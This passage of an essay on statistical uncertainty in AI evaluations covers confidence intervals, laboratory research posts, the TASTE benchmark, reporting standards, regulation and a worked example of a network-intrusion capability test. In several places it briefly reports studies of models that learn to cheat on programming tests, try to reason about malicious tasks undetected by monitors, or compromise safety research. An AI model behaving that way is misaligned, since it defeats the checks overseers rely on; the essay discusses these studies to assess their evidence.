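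Recht's alternative is also unavailable for much of the evidence in system cards. Developers don't release the weights of their strongest models, and they have good reasons not to publish some biological and cyber tests. Recht would say that outsiders can learn little from closed systems anyway, but developers base release decisions on these results. A clear account of the counts and uncertainty is more valuable when nobody outside can rerun the test.

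The statistician Gelman takes a position between the two in *Steering a middle ground between two extreme takes on the role of statistics* (2025). He calls the NeurIPS checklist "ridiculously detailed" and its focus on significance and error bars a bad idea, but he denies that a bad checklist shows statistics to be a set of arbitrary rules. He values practices such as preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before collecting data, but doesn't want to make them compulsory. Recht says he strongly agrees with this, so part of their dispute is about what a conference should require. NeurIPS could address much of the criticism by dropping the language of significance and still asking for the four facts about an error bar. None of them requires a significance test, and an author can usually state all four in a sentence or two.

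## Reading a laboratory's research post

Conferences can make authors answer a checklist of questions, including some about error bars, because authors want their papers accepted. A laboratory that publishes a study on its own site faces no such requirement. Some laboratories still report uncertainty in their posts more carefully than many conference authors do, so a reader has to judge each study separately.

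### Routes to publication

Some studies appear only as a post, so the laboratory decides whether and how to check them before publication. Colleagues can be good reviewers because they may have access to the data, the code and the unreleased model. But they share an employer with the authors, and outsiders can't see what they objected to. Laboratories can also bring in a competitor. In August 2025, for example, Anthropic published findings from a pilot alignment evaluation with OpenAI.

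Other posts come with a longer paper, on the laboratory's site or on arXiv, a server for preprints, which may not have been peer reviewed. arXiv's moderators check that a paper is on topic and in scholarly form, but not that its results are right. A preprint gives readers more detail to check, but it may not have been checked independently. Some preprints include a completed conference checklist, usually because the authors used the conference's template, but a reviewer may not have read the answers.

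Authors can report uncertainty well without a checklist. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), a preprint on how well AI models design experiments, gives 95% confidence intervals in its abstract. The best of 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert on each task, with an interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because the test has only eight tasks, but readers can see at once that the model's advantage could be slight.

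The interval in the same abstract doesn't account for the choice of measure, which matters far more here than sampling error. On the efficiency measure, frontier models have doubled their performance about every 3.0 months since December 2025, with an interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months. On final scores, they have doubled it every 14.6 months, with no recent change in the trend. Sherburn helps readers by reporting both measures. Outsiders can't rerun the test because Sherburn is withholding the tasks to keep them out of training data.

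A laboratory can also submit a study to a conference months after posting it. The checklist then applies, and reviewers can ask for missing counts or a narrower claim. By then, others may have been quoting the original number for half a year. A reader who finds a reviewed version can compare its abstract with the post to see whether the number of trials, the intervals or the strength of the main claim changed. Acceptance alone is weak evidence that the authors dealt with uncertainty well, because NeurIPS tells reviewers that a "no" on its checklist is typically not a reason to reject a paper.

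Public comments are the fastest outside check. A commenter on one 2026 forum post found a mistake in a chart just by comparing two dates. The chart listed Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, as having memorized a paper that came out in December. But authors don't have to reply, and commenters look at whatever interests them, so a lack of criticism may only mean that nobody checked.

### What a few posts disclose

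The studies below illustrate how reporting varies. They are too few, and too heavily drawn from one company, to show what is typical.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic post from August 2026 by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, describes how AI agents invented training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and sycophancy. The researchers report that the strongest methods reduced the targeted failures significantly. As with the attacker prompts in SHADE-Arena, choosing the strongest of many methods favours those that scored well partly by luck, so a fair estimate needs new tests. The team ran several, including a behavioural audit over long conversations and a trial on a model 4.5 times larger, and the best method still worked.

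Some of the team's charts show "safety headroom closed", the share of the gap between a model's original score and a perfect score that a method removes. This puts different tests on one scale, but it also magnifies chance variation when the original score is high. If a model fails 24 of 500 items before training and 12 afterwards, the chart would show 50% of the headroom closed, based on a difference of 12 answers. Assuming the two counts are independent, the standard error of the logarithm of their ratio is √(1/24 + 1/12), or 0.35, and the 95% interval for the headroom closed runs from about 0% to 75%. Comparing the results item by item could narrow this interval.

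Studies that train models have another source of uncertainty, the random seed of the training run. Asking one trained model 10,000 questions can give a very narrow interval, but the interval describes only that model. Suppose the scores of models trained the same way with different seeds have a standard deviation of 5 points. A result from one training run then has a margin of at least ±10 points as an estimate of the training method's average score, however many questions the researchers ask. With five runs, the margin falls to about ±4. A reader of a training study should therefore look for the number of trained models as well as the number of test items.

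In its summary of the automated research, Anthropic cautions that the audit is only a proxy for real misalignment and that the team didn't test whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks. It calls the results "early positive signals". It also released the software that runs the agents so others can repeat the work.

The number of training runs matters even more for a negative result. Anthropic's 2025 study *Training fails to elicit subtle reasoning in current language models* investigated whether models could reason about malicious tasks without being caught, and found that monitoring both the reasoning and the output prevented this. The title usefully limits the claim to current models. The strength of the result depends on how hard and how often the team tried. If five independent training runs had all failed, for example, the zero-event formula would still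 allow a success rate of up to 45% for such runs.

Anthropic's one-line summary of another 2025 study, on "inoculation prompting", leaves out such limits. The researchers trained a model on examples of cheating in programming tests, with prompts that asked it to cheat. According to the summary, the model "does not learn to hack". That is a rate of zero, but the summary omits the number of models and test prompts, so a reader has to go to the paper to judge the claim.

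Laboratories also choose which studies to publish. Suppose a laboratory tests 100 ideas, of which 10 work. If each study has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm, the laboratory will get 8 true positives and 4.5 false positives on average. If it posts only the positive results, more than a third of its posts will be wrong, even though each result was significant at the 5% level. Readers can't calculate the share of wrong posts for any real laboratory because they don't know how many studies it left unpublished. It helps to publish failed studies, as Anthropic did with subtle reasoning, and failures within a study, as Williams and colleagues at OpenAI did with their worst forecast.

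### TASTE and its 92 pairs

In *TASTE*, an Anthropic post of 28 August, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) examine whether AI models can judge proposals for safety research. They found that the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs of proposals, and they estimate that another researcher would agree on 77%. This comparison could influence how much laboratories trust a model's judgment when automating safety research, which they want to do partly because AI development may outpace human researchers.

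Baig and colleagues describe in the full paper how they made the test. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each question. They worked alone at first, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The team kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher was strongly confident about both and scored them at least two points apart. That researcher's preference became the correct answer.

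A score of 60% means 55 correct answers out of 92, or possibly 55½, because the team gives half a mark when a model is exactly undecided. Half marks do occur, since three models scored 56% and only 51½ out of 92 rounds to that. If each pair counts as one independent trial, the Wilson interval for 55 out of 92 runs from 50% to 69%. In the post, Baig and colleagues likewise give intervals of roughly ±10 points for each model and warn that comparing models on so few pairs is difficult.

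A model that guesses on all 92 pairs would get 50% on average, with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 92), or 5.2 points, so the 95% range for guessing has an upper end of 60.2%. The paper describes Fable 5 as narrowly above chance, but that depends on half a pair, because 55 correct answers (59.8%) would fall just inside the range and 55½ (60.3%) just outside it. By an exact calculation, a guessing model would get at least 55 right 3.8% of the time.

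The team also tested 19 models, which makes a high top score more likely by chance. If all 19 had guessed independently, at least one would have reached 55 correct answers about half the time. Models tend to make similar choices, which lowers that probability, but Fable 5's score is still poor evidence that it can do the task. The 19 scores have a standard deviation of 5.1 points, almost exactly what independent guessing would produce. The chart of their scores is therefore not much evidence that the models differ in research judgment, though they may well differ.

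### Why the interval is too narrow

The 92 pairs are not independent, as Baig and colleagues acknowledge. They come from only 50 proposals, four of which appear in ten pairs each. If a researcher gave one of those four a very low score, it loses nearly every pair it is in, so a model that also rates it poorly gets up to ten correct answers from one judgment. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly old model, seems to have benefited from this. It scored 56% overall but only 40% on the 52 pairs without the four proposals, so it must have got about 30 of the other 40 right.

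If the results of pairs that share one of the four proposals have a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is about 2.2, and Fable 5's margin of error grows from ±10 points to about ±15. One proposal originally appeared in 40 pairs. To reduce this overlap, the team limited each proposal to ten appearances, which cut the test from 166 pairs to 92. The team also reports that Fable 5 scored 62% when the four proposals were excluded.

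The human figure is uncertain too. Researchers outside the original discussion had a clear preference on 85 of the 92 pairs and agreed with the answer on 77.4%. If those pairs are independent, the interval runs from about 68% to 85%. If the team had randomly chosen which pairs to drop under the ten-pair limit, the figure could have been anywhere from 70% to 82%. On the 52 pairs, the human figure is about 70%. That is only 8 points above Fable 5's, a gap of less than one standard error. On the full test the gap is about 18 points, with an interval from 4 to 31 if pairs are independent, and a design effect above about 1.7 would make it non-significant. Fable 5 probably does worse than the researchers, but how much worse is very uncertain.

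The agreement between researchers also depends heavily on the filters. According to the post, the discussion stage and the confidence filter together raised agreement from 53% to 68%. The paper's breakdown makes the role of discussion look less certain. Across all confidence levels, agreement was 53% before discussion and 49% afterwards. Among strongly confident judgments it rose from 59% to 68%, but with only 76 comparisons before and 65 after, a rise of that size could easily be chance. The team tested several combinations of filters on the same data before choosing one with high agreement, which tends to inflate the estimate. However, it thinks its method of comparing scores from different researchers slightly underestimates agreement.

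One researcher supplied about 40% of the correct answers. The test therefore partly measures how well a model predicts one person's taste, and adding more pairs from the same person wouldn't make the result more representative of the field. In the main set-up, the model is asked to predict a particular researcher's scores. Asking for the model's own opinion instead changes which model comes first. The table gives the accuracy of three models in six of the paper's set-ups.

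| Set-up | Fable 5 | Kimi K3 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring guide only (the headline result) | 60% | 59% | 51% |
| No guide or examples | 46% | 58% | 46% |
| Examples of researchers' scores only | 54% | 65% | 35% |
| Guide and examples | 59% | 66% | 41% |
| Guide only, model's own opinion | 60% | 60% | 62% |
| Guide only, without the four frequent proposals | 62% | 52% | 56% |

Kimi K3, a Chinese model, beats Fable 5 in three of the six set-ups, ties with it in another, and trails it by about one pair in the headline result. The team left out the examples because models that saw them often relied on crude rules in their written justifications, such as which techniques a researcher likes. But the team made this choice after seeing how models used the examples, and no interval around 60% accounts for it. The claim that the best models scored about 60% is safer than the claim that Fable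 5 is the best.

The evidence that Fable 5 improves with more computing power is somewhat stronger. Its score rose from 48% (about 44 of 92 correct) at low effort to 60% (about 55) at maximum effort. This rise is significant under the paired comparison described earlier if no more than 31 of the 92 verdicts changed, ignoring the shared proposals. Fable 5 also improved by 12 points when it scored proposals one at a time. But it was the only model to improve in both settings, and a pattern found in one model out of many needs a new test.

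### The November rerun

In November 2026 Sarah Wang reran TASTE on newer models and reported that two scored near chance and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it. Zvi is probably summarizing the same work in *AI #195* when he writes that once a shortcut is removed, scores fall over time, especially for OpenAI's models, until they drop below chance. His sentence doesn't include counts or an interval, or explain the shortcut. The shortcut may be the four frequent proposals, since they helped Haiku 4.5 so much.

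"Below chance" could mean a score under 50%, or a score too low to be likely from guessing. A guessing model would often score 47% or lower. To fall below the 95% range for guessing, a model would have to get at most 36 of the 92 pairs right (39%), or at most 18 of the 52 pairs without the four proposals (35%). If Wang tested three models that were all guessing, at least one would score that low on the full test about 7% of the time.

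Some models had already done so in August. On the 52 pairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 27% and Claude Opus 4.6 29%. Guessing would very rarely give 27%, even allowing for the number of models tested. Reversing all of Gemini's answers would give 73%, which suggests that the model responds to real features of the proposals but values them differently from the researchers. Zvi similarly suggests that the models may have a different research philosophy.

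Baig and colleagues found one such difference. The researchers were told not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models did so anyway. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, Opus 5 agreed with the researchers 22% of the time when it could see the question and 39% when it couldn't. Across five leading models, hiding the question raised accuracy on these pairs by an average of 17 points. With only 18 pairs, 17 points is about three pairs per model. The result is more convincing because most of the 19 models moved in the same direction.

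If newer models follow instructions more closely, they could score lower on TASTE without being worse at judging research. To check this, someone would need to run old and new models on the same pairs with the question hidden. The rerun came less than three months after the post, when a conference might still have been reviewing the original paper. This was possible because Anthropic gives safety researchers access to the test on request.

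### What the post leaves to the paper

The post gives intervals of about ±10 points, which is more information than many system cards disclose. But the ±10 is in a caption well below the opening summary, which gives 60% and 77% without intervals. The post is still clearer on this point than the paper, which has a chart showing the range for guessing instead of an interval for each model.

The paper is much better than the post on most other points. It gives the 52-pair results, the share of answers from one researcher and the range of human agreement under other choices of pairs, none of which the post mentions in its text. The paper also explains what the team did when Fable 5 refused to answer. They used the model's answer with the proposals in the opposite order, or its answer at lower effort if there was none, or, if neither existed, the answer from another model, Opus 4.8. This affected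 9 of 184 combinations of pair and prompt, so it could hardly have changed the main conclusion, but readers should know about it because the score is so close to the edge of the range expected by chance.

In one place the post gives a more favourable number than the paper. To support the idea that future models could catch up with humans, Baig and colleagues point out that Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. The model could see the questions in that version of the test. The paper also reports that it scored 61% on the same pairs with the questions hidden. The average of the two would be fairer, because the headline score combines both versions.

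The paper's reproducibility statement, which the ICLR conference encourages, lists where to find the prompts, the settings, the scoring rule and the policy on refusals, but it doesn't mention uncertainty. A reviewer using the NeurIPS checklist could reasonably ask for three additions that would need no new data: an interval beside each score, an explanation of how the interval accounts for repeated proposals, and a correction for testing 19 models.

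Those questions would probably miss a problem that a reader raised in a public comment on the forum version. The researchers had discussed and revised their judgments, while each model had answered alone. One of the team accepted that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. The conclusion on Anthropic's blog lacks this qualification, which affects how far the result applies, because "experts" could mean people working alone, and before discussion the researchers agreed with each other hardly more often than they would by chance.

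### Fast results and their later use

The best argument for posts is that AI models change faster than conferences can review papers. TASTE included Opus 5, which had come out five weeks earlier. By November, Anthropic and OpenAI had both released newer models, so a paper held for review would have described models that many users had stopped using. Speed matters most for warnings. If a laboratory finds that a monitoring method fails, other developers need to know before the next conference deadline, even if the failure rate is uncertain.

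Posts are also a good place for small negative results, which conference reviewers may find too minor. A laboratory can label a result as preliminary, correct it later, or invite others to repeat it. TASTE is a fairly good example. It gives the counts and states its main weaknesses, its data were shared with other researchers, and a rerun followed within months.

When other people quote the result, they tend to leave out the uncertainty. The counts are in the paper, the interval is in a caption and the caveats are in an appendix, but people repeat the 60%. Zvi's sentence about the rerun says that scores are falling below chance, and leaves out that the test had 92 pairs, several prompts and one dominant judge. He writes a weekly digest of AI news and can't reproduce every caveat, but his readers can't tell whether the drop was two pairs or twenty. A label such as "early positive signals"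 is lost just as easily.

Peer review wouldn't prevent this. Most of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues examined had passed review at leading conferences without using uncertainty estimates to compare results, and people quote reviewed papers carelessly too. Review does let someone outside the laboratory require a change before the claim spreads. A laboratory can get part of that benefit by sending a draft of its post to an outside critic and publishing the critic's comments with the post. It can also put the interval in the same sentence as the headline number, so that anyone who copies the number is likely to copy the interval too.

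## Writing a result that a reader can check

Developers can choose to follow a reporting standard for system cards, which conference checklists don't cover. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out what a developer should disclose about each benchmark it uses to test whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. They revised the standard after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its 28 criteria include reporting the number of test items and the findings that would have changed the developer's conclusion. The criteria cover only the reporting, so a report on a badly designed test can meet all of them if it describes the test completely.

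### What STREAM requires on uncertainty

Each criterion is worth a full point, half a point or nothing. To earn half a point on uncertainty, a developer must report a measure such as a standard error or a confidence interval beside the score, and must state the level of any interval (95%, for example). To earn the full point, the developer must also state how many times it ran each model on the test and give the uncertainty in the text, a table or a clearly labelled chart. McCaslin and colleagues' example of good reporting gives a mean of 47.3%, with a 95% interval from 42.1% to 52.5%, from ten independent runs of the whole test. Judged on its text alone, the Fable 5.1 card does not earn even half a point for its two long virology tasks, because it gives the scores of 0.81 and 0.87 without an interval.

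A developer could earn STREAM's full point with an interval that leaves out a large source of error. In another example, McCaslin and colleagues give the standard deviation of the same invented scores as 8.2 points. Over ten runs, the standard error is 8.2/√10, or 2.6 points, and twice that is the ±5.2 in the model answer. The interval therefore covers only the variation between runs. If the test had 48 questions, as in a third example, the choice of questions could contribute a margin of up to ±14 points. STREAM would be stronger if it also required developers to state what the interval covers, as NeurIPS does.

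Several other criteria cover what readers need to check an interval. They require the developer to state the number of items and, if it used part of a longer test, how it chose that part. The developer also has to name the scores that would be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the capability, and say whether it chose them before or after the test. Any human baseline needs its own measure of uncertainty. All of this has to be in the system card, so that readers don't have to search for the paper that introduced the benchmark.

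### Three system cards from 2025

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to the cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of that spring. For most tests, two researchers scored every criterion independently, and then all three met to settle disagreements, occasionally by majority vote. Only one scored the Gemini card initially. They sent their judgments to the companies' safety teams for comment before finalizing them. All three had helped to write STREAM, so they knew what each criterion meant but were not neutral about whether it was reasonable.

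OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which has questions about problems in laboratory work. Only Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals for it, but it left out the human experts' scores, which the other two included. Each company could have improved its card by including both.

For 16 of the 23 criteria in the comparison, at least one card met the criterion at least partly, and for 8 of them at least one card met it fully. No card met that many for any single test. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory protocols and 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions. Anthropic's best result for a test was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

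None of the cards met the other seven criteria. Reed and colleagues highlight three of these: an example question from the test, full details of the elicitation, and concrete findings that would have changed the conclusion. Companies may have security or commercial reasons to withhold questions and elicitation methods. Those reasons apply less to the third criterion, since OpenAI already sets "indicative thresholds" for internal use and could publish them. Reed and colleagues accept that companies may prefer to weigh the evidence as a whole, and suggest that companies publish in advance a list of results that would worry them, without binding themselves to it.

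Three cards from one spring can't represent current practice, and the researchers' impression was that reporting had become more detailed over time.

### Wider reviews in 2026

Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* summarizes a review by a security centre at Simula, a Norwegian research institute. The reviewers compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. They found that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because these depend on Anthropic's internal software, proprietary methods, large computing budgets or settings that the public can't use. They found similar practices at the other companies, but said Anthropic gave more information than its competitors about model comparisons and about test answers that had leaked into training data.

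The reviewers also criticize Anthropic for putting a serious result under a reassuring headline. UK AISI had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research. If that ratio came from 7 cases against 1 in equal numbers of independent trials, the 95% range would be about 0.9 to 57, which includes 1, or no difference. If it came from 70 cases against 10, the range would be about 3.6 to 14.

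*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents software that gathers published scores and checks what information comes with them. It covers about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. At least one basic detail needed to reproduce the score, such as a setting that controls how the model generates text, was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. The software draws on existing databases, so some of the missing details may be available elsewhere.

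For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had published a score. Where several organizations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half of cases. A developer's own uncertainty interval usually doesn't cover such differences.

### What laws and official guidance require

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 21 laws, company policies and other governance frameworks and found that most lacked guidance on rigorous reporting. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published later that year, has more detailed reporting rules.

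Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a company that signs must send the EU's AI Office a report before it puts a covered model on the market. The report must contain all evaluation results relevant to the model's most serious risks and explain how the company ran and scored the tests and elicited the model's abilities. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. Five samples show an official what a test was like, but they are too few to estimate a rate.

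The Code deals with uncertainty mainly through a safety margin. A company that judges a risk acceptable must set a margin that accounts for weak elicitation, later improvements in capability and the past accuracy of similar assessments. It must also describe this margin and the foreseeable conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. STREAM requires something similar.

The Code doesn't list confidence intervals or numbers of runs among the things the report must contain. But *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, points out that an appendix to the Code requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The AI Office therefore probably has grounds to ask for confidence intervals and numbers of runs.

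Signing the Code is optional. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The Commission can enforce the Act's rules on these models from 2 August 2026.

California requires developers of frontier models to publish transparency reports that anyone can read, while the reports required by the EU Code go to a regulator. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that California's reports must summarize a model's capabilities, the results of risk assessments and any third-party evaluations. These summaries give a reader less to check than the full set of results that the EU Code requires. The California Legislature's *SB 53* also requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks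 from using their models internally, which they can submit confidentially.

US federal guidance is voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. ExecutiveGov reports that the draft recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors and qualifying claims appropriately. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) adds that NIST separates the randomness in a model's answers from the choice of test items, and suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for each item as well as totals.

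NIST's draft treats repeated runs as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, but the Princeton researchers wanted them to be a basic requirement. In more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, they found that newer models were much more accurate but only slightly more reliable. Requiring repeated runs makes sense for claims about reliability, but for measuring average performance, the money is often better spent on new test items.

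NIST's *New Report*, on the statistical models of Keller and colleagues, argues that evaluators should also state the assumptions behind their calculations. It notes that two AI models can differ significantly on a benchmark's questions but not on the wider population of similar questions.

### Planning a test

A developer that wants readers to be able to check its result has to make several decisions before testing. Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model can break into simulated company networks.

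The company starts by writing down a claim and the result that would defeat it. The claim is that the model succeeds in fewer than half of its attempts at tasks like those in the test. The company will add safeguards unless the whole 95% interval is below 50%. If an outsider holds a dated copy of this rule, readers can check that the company didn't change it after seeing the score. Because the claim is about tasks like those in the test, the interval has to account for uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

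The company then decides how precise the score needs to be. Solving the usual formula for a 95% margin gives the number of independent trials needed for a margin of *d* around a score of *p*:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

For a margin of ±5 points around a score of 50%, the company needs 3.8416 × 0.25 / 0.0025 = 384.16 trials, which rounds up to 385. The table gives the number of trials for other margins and scores.

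| Margin | Score near 50% | Score near 20% | Score near 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±5 points | 385 | 246 | 139 |
| ±3 points | 1,068 | 683 | 385 |
| ±2 points | 2,401 | 1,537 | 865 |
| ±1 point | 9,604 | 6,147 | 3,458 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many trials, so the company should aim for no more precision than the decision requires. If it expects the model to score 42%, about 300 independent trials give it an 80% chance of an interval that stays below 50%, but if it expects 47%, it needs about 2,200 for the same chance. To claim that something almost never happens, the company would instead use the zero-event formula, which requires 299 trials without the event for an upper bound of 1%.

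Repeated attempts at the same task are worth less than independent trials, but they may also be cheaper. Let each new task cost *a* and each attempt cost *b*. With *K* tasks and *m* attempts at each, the total cost is *K*(*a* + *mb*). As in the earlier section on repeated runs, the variance of the score is (*B* + *W*/*m*)/*K*, where *B* comes from differences between tasks and *W* from inconsistency on the same task. To reach a chosen variance *V*, the company needs *K* = (*B* + *W*/*m*)/*V* tasks, which makes the total cost

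( *Ba* + *Wb* + *Bbm* + *Wa*/*m* ) / *V*

Only *Bbm* and *Wa*/*m* change with the number of attempts. Their product is fixed, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, and the cheapest design has

*m* = √( (*a*/*b*) × (*W*/*B*) )

Suppose a task costs $500 to write and check, each attempt costs $20, and *B* and *W* are equal, as they roughly were for Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench-Science. The best number of attempts per task, *m*, is then √25, or five. The company needs 231 tasks to match the precision of 385 independent trials, at a cost of about $139,000. One attempt at each of 385 tasks would cost about $200,000, and ten attempts at each of 212 tasks would cost about $148,000. If the tasks already exist and cost nothing to add, the company should use as many as it can and attempt each one once. It can estimate *B* and *W* from an older model's results or from a small pilot.

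The company builds 240 tasks, in case some break. It decides in advance what will justify leaving a task out, such as a simulated network that fails to start for every model, and logs each task it leaves out. If it chose which tasks to drop after seeing the model's answers, it could raise or lower the score without meaning to. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends a similar log for changes to prompts and scoring, with the reason for each change and its effect on the results.

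To calculate the interval, the company first averages the scores from all attempts at each task, as Anthropic recommends. The 95% interval is the overall score plus or minus 1.96*s*/√*K*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the *K* task averages. The earlier cautions about clustered items and small tests also apply.

### The same result written badly and well

In this invented example, the company might publish the following:

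> Model X scored 42.0% ± 1.4% on our internal network security evaluation, well below our level of concern. Repeated testing confirmed the result. Model X improves on the previous model.

The "±1.4%" is one standard error from a calculation that treats every attempt as independent. The correct 95% margin is more than three times as wide. Readers can't find that out, because the entry omits the number of tasks, the number of attempts and the level of concern. A better entry would be longer:

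> Model X succeeded in 487 of 1,160 attempts to break into simulated company networks (42.0%, 95% confidence interval 37.1% to 46.9%). We made five attempts at each of 232 tasks and calculated the interval from the task averages, so it includes the uncertainty from our choice of tasks. For these 232 tasks alone, the margin is ±2.0 points. The numbers of tasks with 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 successes were 74, 35, 26, 26, 33 and 38. Before testing, we decided to add safeguards unless the whole interval was below 50%. It was, so we did not add them. We excluded eight other tasks because their networks failed to start for every model. Including them would put the score between 40.6% and 43.9%. We counted 31 refusals as failures; counting them as successes would raise the score to 44.7%. The previous model scored 36.5% on the same tasks, 5.5 points lower (95% interval for the paired difference 2.0 to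 9.0). The interval for Model X's score does not account for weak elicitation or differences between simulated and real networks. On 40 separate practice tasks, our best prompts and tools raised the score by 12 points over our standard ones (95% interval 4 to 20), and users may find better prompts and tools. An outside evaluator has the tasks and transcripts and has confirmed our counts.

A reader can recompute the main result from the six task counts. They add up to 232 tasks and 487 successes, and the standard deviation of the task averages is 0.379. Dividing that by √232 gives a standard error of 2.5 points and a margin of ±4.9 points. The counts also show that the model always failed 74 tasks and always solved 38, so it was consistent on about half of them.

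Readers can also check whether different assumptions would change the company's decision. If all the refusals had been successes, the top of the interval would be about 49.5%, just under the 50% threshold. If the model had also solved the excluded tasks every time, the top would be about 51%, and the company's rule would have required safeguards. That combination is unlikely, but the short entry didn't give readers enough information to consider it.

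### Cost, deadlines, secrecy and elicitation

Precise results are expensive, especially when a model works for many hours on each task. But a company can calculate an interval from data it already has. If a model attempts 34 long tasks once each and succeeds at about half, the margin is about ±17 points. The company can report that margin and make a more modest claim. It can also save money by running fewer tasks when a score is far from the threshold. One success in 20 independent tasks gives a Wilson interval with an upper limit of 24%, which is enough to support a claim that the success rate is below 50%.

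Explaining the result also takes little effort. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for STREAM and found that a few sentences were enough for many criteria. Effort is a stronger objection for studies with human experts, because every extra data point takes a specialist's time.

Release deadlines limit how many trials a company can run and how long its staff can think about the results, but the company can still choose a threshold or write the analysis software before the model is ready. One STREAM criterion covers how long staff had to interpret the results before deployment. A company can add data to a card later, as OpenAI did with the Astra card, but this can't improve a release decision it has already made.

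The invented company's rule also settles in advance what to do if the evidence is still unclear at a deadline. If time runs out after 100 independent trials and the score is 42%, the interval reaches about 52%, so the company adds safeguards. Under this rule, a company that runs too few trials makes it harder to clear its own model. If the rule required safeguards only when the whole interval was above 50%, running too few trials would make the model easier to clear.

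Developers often have to keep parts of dangerous-ability tests secret, mainly the tasks. The six counts in the longer entry don't identify which tasks the model solved. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one example question with the sensitive parts removed, and think the risk of contaminating future training data is low. Sometimes even a score could help an attacker, for example by showing that a model is good at a particular step in making a weapon. STREAM allows such details to be withheld by a developer that gives them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and prints that party's statement in the card. The statement is more useful if it confirms specific facts, such as the counts and the exclusions, than if it only describes the testing as rigorous.

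Sampling error is often smaller than the error from poor elicitation or a badly chosen test format. OpenAI reported that o3 and an older model, o1, both scored 59% on a version of the virology test with one correct choice per question. On a harder version, which requires a model to pick every correct choice, the test's designers, SecureBio, later found that o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A narrow interval around 59% would have made it look more certain that o3 had not improved.

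Companies still need intervals to find out how much elicitation matters. The invented company measured a gain of 12 points from better prompts and tools, with an interval of 4 to 20, so it can be fairly confident that the gain was not luck. It chose its prompts on separate practice tasks because choosing the best of several on the final test would have inflated the score. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU Code also requires companies that sign it to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods and to match the abilities of the people who might misuse the model.

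When a company claims that its model is below a threshold, it should therefore leave a margin for elicitation methods it hasn't thought of. The top of the invented company's interval is 3 points below its 50% mark. If users found prompts and tools that added another 4 points, a third of what the company's own staff gained, the interval would cross that mark. A 40% mark would have allowed for such gains, and under it Model X would have needed the extra safeguards.
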